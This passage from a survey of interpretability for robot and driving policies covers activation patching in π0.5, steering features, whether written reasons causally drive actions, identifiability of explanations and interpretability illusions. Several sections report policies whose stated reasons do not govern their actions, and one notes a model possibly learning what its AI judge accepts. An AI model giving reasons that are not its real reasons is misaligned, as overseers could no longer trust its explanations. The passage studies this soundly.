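They also amplified features in the action expert and measured how high the simulated arm lifted a bowl. Amplifying one top-ranked feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts. Amplifying a randomly chosen feature raised it by 6.1 cm, and the arm succeeded in all 30. The random feature had no label, so its effect on the motion could not confirm one.

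Jin and colleagues instructed a physical Mobile ALOHA robot to approach either red or yellow chips. When they suppressed selected features in layer 17 of the expert, the gripper ended up farther from the requested chips. This doesn't show that any of the features represents colour, and they say that reliable control over the target remains future work.

### Replaying one task's activations during another

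Grant and colleagues patched whole layers instead of editing single features. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then injected them while the model ran in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the model's actions were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the requested one. π0.5 completed the requested task in only 2.6% of the episodes. When they injected random vectors of the same size instead, the actions were closer to those of the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give.

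They repeated this on a physical UR10e arm with π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. Injecting activations recorded during block stacking made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 attempts when the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26. The arm never did the other task in 49 attempts without injected activations, and did it once in 48 with random ones. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. They conclude that the model contains "coordinate-bound motor programs", which replay a path to fixed coordinates instead of locating the object.

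The injection itself could produce this result in any policy. It overwrites the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every action position, so the current image can no longer affect the action. The paper's own formula for the outcome is

action = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise),

which has no term for the current scene. On the physical arm, the researchers also reused the recorded noise, so the two noise terms cancel. A recording of the motor commands, played back from the same starting position, would also have sent the arm to the old location every time.

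Without the injection, the policy reached for the displaced object, which suggests that it can use vision to find an object that has moved, at least on this task pair. The experiment shows that the last layers carry enough information to determine the movement, but not that the policy normally stores a path to fixed coordinates.

Behavioural tests give better evidence that π0.5 depends on position. Its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects from their usual places. Grant and colleagues also found a run of 25 similar starting layouts in which π0.5 failed every time, although it succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 attempts in the neighbouring runs. These results show that the policy is brittle but don't locate the cause inside the network.

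The comparison between models has a similar problem, because the two models were tested differently. SmolVLA, a smaller model, followed the recorded task in only 52.1% of episodes, which Grant and colleagues attribute to the way its vision-language model and expert are connected. But for technical reasons they replaced the whole output of a layer in π0.5 and only the feed-forward contribution in SmolVLA. Information about the current scene could still pass through SmolVLA's layers, which may explain much of the difference.

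### Does the fault lie in the action pathway?

When an object moves and a robot fails, the model may have located the object incorrectly, or located it correctly but produced the wrong movement. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to changes that training causes in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues report that their probes find "grounding intact (over 99% decodable)" and conclude instead that the fault lies later, in the action pathway.

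Grounding means connecting the words of the instruction to the right object in the image. PaliGemma's 99.3% result comes from a probe that identifies the type of prompt, such as a normal instruction or an empty one. The prompt is part of the model's input, so a probe can identify it even if the visual encoder has encoded the wrong location for the soup can. A probe for the robot's goal, which is closer to grounding, reached at most 76.4%.

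π0.5 also doesn't reliably follow the prompt. When told *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a probe to read the object's position, then move the object and check the probe's output in episodes where the robot fails. If the probe reads the correct position from PaliGemma but the arm goes elsewhere, the fault is probably in a later part of the model. Researchers could test this causally by correcting the position in the activations and checking whether the arm then succeeds.

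Another experiment by Grant and colleagues gives much more convincing evidence of what PaliGemma contributes. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's position. This direction was the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. The table gives the results for π0.5 on ten simulated tasks.

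| Input to the model | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2 of 150 |

The edit happens early in PaliGemma, so the rest of the network still has to use the image and produce the movement. The random direction shows that an arbitrary change isn't enough, and the other task's edit shows that the direction is specific to its task. This is good evidence that the direction encodes the goal. It could still encode one memorised task rather than a combination of "soup" and "basket", because the researchers computed each direction in the same scene where they tested it. They also didn't test it against a competing instruction.

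### Changing the target against the instruction

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes such a test. The study questions whether a feature should be a single number. A gripper's position varies in three dimensions, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may split that range among many features. A *block-sparse featurizer* groups several numbers into one feature, which contributes

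z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃

to the reconstruction, where the d's are learned directions. The three numbers switch on or off together, and their values show where in the range the activation lies.

The researchers trained both kinds of featurizer on about 52 million activations from the robot model MolmoAct2. They then instructed the policy to pick up one object, searched for a small set of features that would redirect it to another, and kept that set fixed for new trials. For each of three object pairs, they ran 20 trials with the objects and basket in random positions. With block features, the robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 for ordinary sparse features. (The main text doesn't specify whether these trials took place on a physical robot.)

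Because the positions changed, the edit couldn't work by replaying a path. The policy had to find the new target and complete the task, which makes these trials stronger evidence for a feature's meaning than a change in speed or height would be. A random edit would be very unlikely to achieve this 56 times. But the search chose features because they redirected the robot. Tests on three object pairs also don't show whether the "banana" features would work in a different task, such as pushing a banana aside.

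The evidence is weaker for edits to the model's visual input or target position. The researchers tested these only on the first group of predicted actions, in 52 comparisons, and block features weren't always better. For edits to the image tokens, ordinary sparse features reproduced 97.3% of the effect of activation patching, compared with 84.6% for standard block features, though more of the ordinary features were needed.

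The study also tested a label without steering. One block feature in π0.5 was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find recoveries in the training data, then trained the model again so that it didn't learn from those moments, about 1.4% of the tokens. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the new model took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified model and 4.3 seconds for a model trained with random data removed. (The paper's text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds for the new and unmodified models, without explaining the discrepancy.) On a physical robot, the new model still succeeded in all 20 undisturbed trials. The behaviour that suffered was the one expected from the label, which shows that the feature detects recoveries but not that the policy needs it to recover.

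### Other scenes and other models

Few of these results carry over unchanged to another model. A single direction restored a task in 113 of 150 attempts with π0.5 but in none of 150 with SmolVLA, where each word position needed its own edit. With OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, no edit of this kind worked much better than the filler alone. Häon and colleagues also found that the meaning of their vectors can change between models and tasks, so a vector labelled "up" in one may behave differently in another.

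Features can also fail to transfer within one model. Grant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on first-layer activations from X-VLA, a model that can control several kinds of robot, as it performed LIBERO tasks. The autoencoder captured 99% of the variance in LIBERO activations, but only 34% when the same kind of model controlled a different simulated arm. By the middle layers, reconstructions were no better than always predicting the average activation.

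## Are the reasons a policy states in words its real reasons?

Some driving and robot models write a few sentences before they act. A driving model might write that it will stop because the left-turn arrow is yellow, and then output a path that slows down. The sentence is much easier to read than a list of features, but it may have had no part in producing the path.

Explanations in words are produced in three ways. A separate language model can describe the policy. Its description can match the policy's behaviour but can't be part of what caused the action. Researchers can also train a policy to report on its own internal state, although the policy may never use the report when choosing actions. Finally, a policy can write its reasons first and use that text as one of its inputs when choosing an action. The text can then influence the action, but it may have no effect.

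### A language model that describes the policy from outside

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, turn a policy's behaviour into words in four steps:

1. DAgger trains a decision tree to copy the policy.
2. For the decision in question, a program follows the tree's route from the first test to the action.
3. Fixed templates turn the tests on that route into text.
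4. A language model receives this text with a description of the task and a few examples, and writes an explanation.

One test task is a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the engineer explores every room before clearing anything, the path through the decision tree checks only which rooms are unexplored. The language model can infer from this that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble.

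Errors can enter at every step. The tree may choose a different action from the policy, or the same action for different reasons, as copies of policies often do. The route through the tree also leaves out anything the tree didn't check to choose that action. When an agent was about to reach its immediate goal, the route contained little information about what came next, and in one set of such cases GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action only 40% of the time.

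The language model then adds its own assumptions. When an exploring agent and a rescuing agent would make the same move, GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as rescuing. Without the tree's route, it never identified the exploring strategy in these states. With the route, it identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases, but the agent's specific goal in only 7. Readers can't be relied on to catch such errors, because the 29 participants in one study couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

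Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on hand-written agents whose goals they knew, so they could check the explanations. But a hand-written program may be much easier for a tree to copy than a neural network is, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about errors in the first step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the explanations represent the policy's actual decision process.

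### Training an agent to report its beliefs

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), tried to make an agent's reports help cause its behavior. Their agent moves through a virtual building to find a duck with a particular name. The ducks occasionally swap names, so the agent must keep track of which duck is in which room. A decoder, much like a probe, turns the agent's memory into a report of the agent's beliefs about where each duck is.

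Roy and colleagues distinguish *correlational* faithfulness, where the agent goes to the room named in its report, from *causal* faithfulness, where changing the report sends the agent to a different room. An ordinary decoder can't have causal faithfulness, because the agent doesn't use its output. Feeding the report back into the agent barely helped, since the agent's memory already held the same information and the agent could ignore the report.

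Roy and colleagues therefore trained the agent to cope with having its memory reset to its state at the start of the episode. After a reset, only the report contained what the agent had learned. Agents trained this way followed altered reports far more often. However, the memory was also reset when the altered reports were tested. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can act on a report after a reset, but not that the report guides it when its memory is intact.

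### Reasons written before the action

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) formally define faithfulness for policies that write text before they act. In their driving model, the text has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a short decision such as "turn right" (z₃). The action a is a planned path, and o stands for the camera images and other observations.

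A policy is *mechanistically faithful* if the text causally mediates the action. If someone overwrites part k of the text with z′, then

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier text) = E[ p(a | z₃) ],

where *do* marks the overwriting and E averages over what the policy writes after the change. On the right-hand side, the path depends only on the final decision, so the images can affect it only through the text. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right, even if the images suggest going straight.

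Almost no useful driving policy could meet this definition if it is taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharp the bend is, so the policy has to get the road's shape from the images. A more realistic question is whether the text strongly influences the action in a way that fits the text's meaning.

Foutter and colleagues consider the mechanistic property impractical to train for directly, so they use a weaker, behavioural one. It checks five pairs:

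F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a).

Each R is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes F zero. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane, F is 1 when the policy describes the tree, gives it as the reason for changing lanes, decides to change lanes and plans a path into the next lane.

If each step really produced the next, the steps should be consistent, so a policy that writes "slow down" and then speeds up fails the test. But consistency doesn't prove that the text produced the path. The network could recognise the tree in the images and plan the path without using the text, while separately writing a description that fits. All five checks would pass because the text and the path would both be based on the same images.

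The training objective rewards accurate paths and consistent text:

maximise E[ −ADE + Σ λ log c(u, v) ].

ADE is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. The sum runs over the five pairs (u, v). For each pair, c is the probability that the pair is consistent, and λ is its weight. A critic model called Pinocchio, trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimates c.

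In every task, the model plans a driving path for a recorded scene but doesn't drive it. The table gives the results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany. All the models first learned from demonstrations, and all but the first were then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward shown in the table.

| Reward | Path error (ADE) | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
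| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and consistent text | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's training produced the most consistent text, with a path error about 4% larger than that of the most accurate model. But Gemini also judged the final results, so the model may have partly learned what Gemini accepts.

Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as a falling cyclist. Their model's text and path both responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading driving model. The test can't show that the path depends on the text, because each can respond to the edited images independently.

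### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies policies that decide, at each point in a group conversation, whether an AI assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice in about 13% of cases. The main policy is Qwen3-8B, a language model that can run with or without written reasoning.

Asking the model for reasons changed its decisions. Without reasoning, it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the share of opportunities to speak that it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. Reasons written in one mode therefore can't explain decisions made in the other.

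The dataset labels each opportunity to speak with one of five reasons, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The model's stated reason matched this label in 37.8% of cases. The figure rose to 42.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and to 47.4% with a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

Mendi and Bent warn that this increase doesn't show that the explanations reflect the model's internal reasoning. The label records why speaking would help the conversation, not why the model spoke, and a model can learn to name the right reason while deciding for other reasons. The labels for the stated reasons are also unreliable. Another language model assigned them, and two people who labelled 120 of the same texts agreed on only 38.3% of them.

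Mendi and Bent also trained probes to predict the decision from the activations. They measured the probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976.

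The two scores can't be read the same way because, by the end of the reasoning, the activations also carry information about the text the model has just written. If the model has written that the assistant should wait, the probe can pick that up whether the text caused the decision or only reported it. Before the reasoning, there is no such text, so a high score then would suggest that the model had already decided and wrote its reasons afterwards. The low score is evidence against this, although the model could store an early decision in a form that a linear probe can't read. Most of these tests also used shortened conversations, and in full ones the early probe found a modest signal.

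Mendi and Bent tested whether the text affects the decision by cutting the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so a large part of the effect comes from disturbing the format. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence than the 27.7% alone that the content has some influence.

The reinforcement-learning bonus had no such control, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage said. The bonus didn't measurably increase the model's dependence on the passage's content.

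### Editing the reasons

The most direct test of whether a policy uses its written reasons is to replace them, keep all other inputs the same, and check whether the action changes as the new text implies. Removing the reasoning tells researchers less. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only minor differences in planning scores. Leaving out information such as the car's speed and past positions caused large drops. The models therefore didn't need the reasoning to plan well, but comparing separately trained models can't show whether one that writes reasons uses them. The models learned from justifications that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the path the human driver took, which may have encouraged them not to use their own reasoning.

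Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, edited the text that driving models wrote in a simulator. They first put each model's own text back in, which changed nothing, as it should. The actions of one model, ORION, generally matched its text well. They then gave ORION, on an empty road, a text it had written while braking, followed by two meaningless versions of that text.

| Text given to ORION | Steps where the planned distance fell | Average change over 3 seconds |
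|---|---|---|
| Original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. The argument that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness holds only if each step responds to the meaning of the one before, but a text can cause an action without its meaning playing a part, as in ORION.

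Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its text less well than ORION's did, but editing its text had the expected effects. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next 2 seconds by 0.35 m on average, while text telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. Ranking the two models by how well their actions matched their text would therefore have put ORION first, even though its stated reasons had no meaningful influence on its actions. The simulator looks unlike Alpamayo's training data, which may have made the model rely more on text than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

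For robot arms, the effect of editing the written reasoning depends on the edit and the task. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new passage of reasoning before every ten actions. In 100 simulated episodes per condition, it completed 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 91% with the stated action reversed (such as "release" instead of "grasp"), and 90% with gibberish. A test of this size could have missed differences of up to about 10 percentage points. The gripper's commands often changed, but not in the direction the text called for.

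Karnik and colleagues also built a system that corrects the reasoning as the model writes it. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate stayed at about 78%. This is what we would expect if the policy doesn't act on its written reasoning.

However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text can strongly affect whether it succeeds. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, where only language determines the goal. Replacing the object names in the reasoning lowered success by about 21 percentage points, even though the instruction was still correct. When they corrupted the instruction instead, supplying correct reasoning recovered more than half of the lost success. Karnik and colleagues also changed object names and found no measurable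 effect, but they used a different set of tasks. In many of the standard tasks, the scene or the instruction may already provide most of the information the policy needs, so the reasoning adds little.

Even when editing a policy's stated reasoning changes its action, the edit may not show that the stated reason matters. In an example from outside robotics, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments that insert part of the reasoning from one decision into another. The agents then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the inserted text, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action they had originally chosen. But a passage of reasoning can reveal the chosen action as well as the reasons for it, so the agents may have been responding to the action rather than the reasons.

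The same problem affects an example from Karnik and colleagues in which Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow. The model generated an instruction to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. The researchers replaced this with an instruction to stop because the arrow was yellow, and the planned path slowed down. The edit changed both the command and the reason, so the model may have followed only the command. To test the reason, researchers could change only the arrow's colour in the text, let the model write the command, and see whether the command and the path both change.

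## Can several explanations fit the same policy equally well?

Editing a stated reason tests it only if the edit separates the reason from everything else that would produce the same action. Other kinds of explanation have the same problem, because several can fit all the evidence and still contradict one another. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If an explanation isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't distinguish it from the others that fit.

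### Three rules for one recording

Suppose a controller has to bring a mass of 1 kg to a target. The mass has position x, measured from the target, and velocity v, and the controller gives it the acceleration

a = −x − 2v.

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the mass to the target, and the second like a brake. If the mass starts at x = 1 with v = −1, it glides to the target with v = −x at every moment. The rules a = x and a = −v then also reproduce every action in the run exactly. Under a = x, the controller pushes the mass away from the target regardless of its velocity, while under a = −v it only brakes, regardless of position.

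| Rule | Action at x = 1, v = −1 | Action at x = 1, v = 1 | Result of using the rule from x = 1, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −x − 2v (true) | 1 | −3 | The mass returns to the target |
| a = x | 1 | 1 | The mass runs away ever faster |
| a = −v | 1 | −1 | The mass stops at x = 2 |

The rule a = x is unstable even on the recorded path, because any small deviation from the path would grow. Infinitely many other rules also fit, since any rule a = px + qv with p − q = 1 gives the right action whenever v = −x. One observation at x = 1, v = 1 adds the condition p + q = −3, which leaves only the true rule, a = −x − 2v. But this assumes that the rule is linear in x and v. Adding 5(x² − v²) to the true rule gives a nonlinear rule that produces the same actions on the recorded path and at the new point.

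Recording runs from other starting points is of limited help, because good control removes the variation an observer needs to tell explanations apart. Here, the controller steers every run towards the same line. From x = 1, v = 1, the position after t seconds is (1 + 2t)e⁻ᵗ, and x + v is 2e⁻ᵗ. After 10 seconds, x + v is less than a tenth of x, and x is about 0.001, so even slight measurement noise would hide the difference between the rules.

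### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers often have to work out how a machine responds to commands by using recordings made while a controller is running it, a task called *closed-loop identification*. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) notes that running the machine without its controller may be unstable, unsafe or too expensive, but that when the controller is running, feedback makes the commands and the measurements depend on each other.

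Suppose the next measurement is αy + βu, where y is the current measurement and u is the command, and the controller always sets u = −0.5y. The next measurement is then (α − 0.5β)y. If the measurement halves at every step, α = 1 and β = 1 fit the data, but so do α = 0.5 and β = 0, which would mean the command has no effect. More generally, identification isn't feasible when the feedback is constant and no outside signal disturbs the loop, according to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019).

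The usual remedy is to add a probing signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a sufficiently rich signal makes one class of linear systems identifiable. Engineers can skip the probing signal if the controller's order or delay is high enough, roughly because the commands then also depend on older measurements. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that prior knowledge of the machine and its controller also matters. But probing disturbs the machine. In an experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a robot strayed further from its intended path when the probing signal's standard deviation was 50 instead of 10.

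These studies identify the machine, whereas explaining a policy means identifying the controller, so they apply only by analogy. In the mass example, a small nudge serves as the probing signal. If v is −0.9 instead of −1 at x = 1, the true rule gives 0.8, a = x gives 1 and a = −v gives 0.9. Someone with a copy of a policy network doesn't need to disturb a machine, because they can enter a new state and read off the action. This tests explanations of the network's outputs, but several explanations of how it computes them may still fit.

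### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether more than one explanation of a network's internals can pass the usual tests. It uses networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

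The researchers tried two strategies. One is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the correct outputs by itself, and then interpret each of its units as a logic gate such as "and". They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers patch those units with activations from a second input, make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. The score is

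interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs of inputs with matching outputs) ÷ (all pairs of inputs).

Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to match them to its units with a perfect score.

In another of their networks, two interpretations of one circuit fit equally well. The circuit's last unit receives two signals, p and q, and can be interpreted as computing either "not p" or "q and not p". The network's inputs produce only three combinations of p and q, and the interpretations agree on all three. They differ only when both signals are 0, which no input produces, so the data can't be used to choose between them, as in the mass example.

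Counting the rival explanations overstates how much some of them differ. In the same network, one algorithm combines "A or B" with "not both", while another combines "neither" with "both". These two algorithms use the same units and only swap the meanings of 0 and 1. Other explanations differ on which of two units represents "A or B", which matters to anyone who wants to edit the network.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the numbers, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found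 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### When the map does the work

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. A single unit rarely encodes a variable, so researchers train a reversible function φ, called an *alignment map*, to find the variable. They apply φ to a layer's activations, replace part of the result with the same part computed from another input, and apply the inverse of φ before running the rest of the network. Most studies restrict φ to linear functions.

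Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that activations in each layer can produce every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Roughly, if a layer preserves the whole input, a complex enough φ can recover the input, run the algorithm, and set the activations to values that produce the required output.

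Suppose the lamp network from the cart-pole example carried the pole's angle in its hidden layer without using it. As long as the bulb works, a complex enough map could match the network perfectly to an algorithm that computes the tipping direction from the angle.

Sutter and colleagues matched language models to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Complex maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The test sentences hadn't been used to train the maps, so an ordinary held-out test didn't reveal the problem. Accuracy was low only when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences.

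### What simplification can hide

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. They simplified one attention layer by keeping only the few directions in which its activations varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified activations seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but to miss finer ones needed for new patterns.

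Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the attention layer to consider only its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. In transformers trained to complete Java code, simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java did not worsen the match.

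The recording of the mass shows how this can happen in control. The recorded states vary only along the direction (1, −1), so a method that keeps only directions with variation would discard (1, 1). But the true rule's action changes three times as much for a step along (1, 1) as for an equal step along (1, −1).

### Does a successful patch find the normal mechanism?

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer's activations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

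0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. If x = 1 and we patch in the activations for an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Replacing the signal would give the same output, but this patch leaves the signal unchanged. Instead, the variation in the disconnected first unit activates the second, which is normally dormant.

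Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences like the one about Juana. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the model's running total of activations reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

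In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that found these directions. When they apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries the signal, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

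However, this result depends on using a direction vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after removal and rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units can give the misleading direction the role of the third unit.

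Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 results because the patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name.

The whole-layer patch is better evidence that the direction isn't part of the normal mechanism, because it transfers everything the layer computes for the other sentence and still doesn't have the expected effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but the researchers consider this unlikely.

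### What carries over to control policies

These four studies examined logic gates, language, code and images, not control policies, so their numbers don't show how many explanations fit Leela or the Sokoban network. But the tests failed to single out one explanation for reasons that don't depend on the task. A test can't separate explanations that agree on everything it checks, and a simplification can discard something that matters only in new situations.

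The theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers networks that choose from a set of outputs. It could apply to single decisions in an Atari game, but it doesn't directly cover continuous motor commands. A policy might also discard input information it doesn't need, which would violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

Leela and the robot models contain feed-forward steps like GPT-2's, so they may also have dormant directions that a patch can activate. Patching a random direction of the same size is a common control, but it doesn't rule this out. A search for directions that change the output could find a dormant pathway that a random direction is unlikely to activate.

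### Ways to rule out rivals

Wider interventions can quickly rule out rival explanations. A single query at x = 1, v = 1 rejects both a = x and a = −v. Moving the tunnel in Breakout similarly tested an interpretation of a heatmap. But an intervention can only distinguish between explanations that predict different results for it. The further it goes from normal operation, the more it may test behaviour that training never shaped.

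Held-out states help if they differ in kind from the original ones. A thousand new states with v = −x would leave the three rules tied, just as new sentences with familiar names failed to expose the complex alignment maps. VIPER's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns how much return a copy loses, not whether the copy uses the network's rule.

Limiting complexity can rule out contrived explanations, but the simplest explanation may be wrong. Both false rules for the mass are simpler than the true one. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks. Sutter and colleagues had more success when they restricted alignment maps to linear functions, whose accuracy roughly followed the language model's performance during training. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so it may have been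 doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Researchers can also fix their predictions before running a test, so that they can't pick whichever of thousands of explanations fits the result. The strongest predictions are those that contradict a plausible rival explanation. The Sokoban test with a long and a short route did this, because a network that compares lengths should have chosen the short one. Still, a successful prediction doesn't rule out any rival that predicts the same result, including those nobody has thought of.

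### Is a non-unique explanation still useful?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the system. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Using either one is harmless. The choice matters for the three rules for the mass, because they agree on the recorded run but make different predictions elsewhere.

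If the mass always starts at x = 1, v = −1 and nothing disturbs it, all three rules predict its motion perfectly. But suppose an engineer removes a sensor to save money, and the controller then treats the missing reading as 0. The rule a = x implies that the velocity sensor is unnecessary, but removing it leaves the controller with a = −x, and the mass swings back and forth around the target forever. The rule a = −v implies that the position sensor is unnecessary, but removing it leaves a = −2v, and the mass stops at x = 0.5, halfway to the target.

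When several explanations fit a policy equally well, they are therefore useful for a decision only if they agree on what matters for that decision. Researchers who can't narrow them down to one can still report what they have in common. For the mass, all the explanations that fit give the same action while v = −x, but they differ on what each sensor contributes.

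## Do explanations help people predict a policy and find its faults?

An explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. A faithful explanation may be too hard to follow, and a wrong one may be easy to follow and convincing. Researchers test this with user studies, in which participants see an explanation and then answer questions or perform a task. Such a study can measure at least four outcomes:

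- understanding the explanation, such as following a decision tree to the right action
- predicting what the policy will do in new situations
- relying on the policy when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong
- finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

People who understand an explanation and can use it to predict a policy's actions may still miss the policy's faults and rely on it when they shouldn't. Suppose ten people read an explanation of the cart-pole network that mistakenly leaves out the lamp. They could all understand it and predict every push while the bulb works, but they would have no reason to check the bulb and would leave the network in charge after the bulb burned out. Ten people who read the correct explanation would predict pushes no better in ordinary episodes, so a study would have to include a dead bulb to reveal a difference between the groups.

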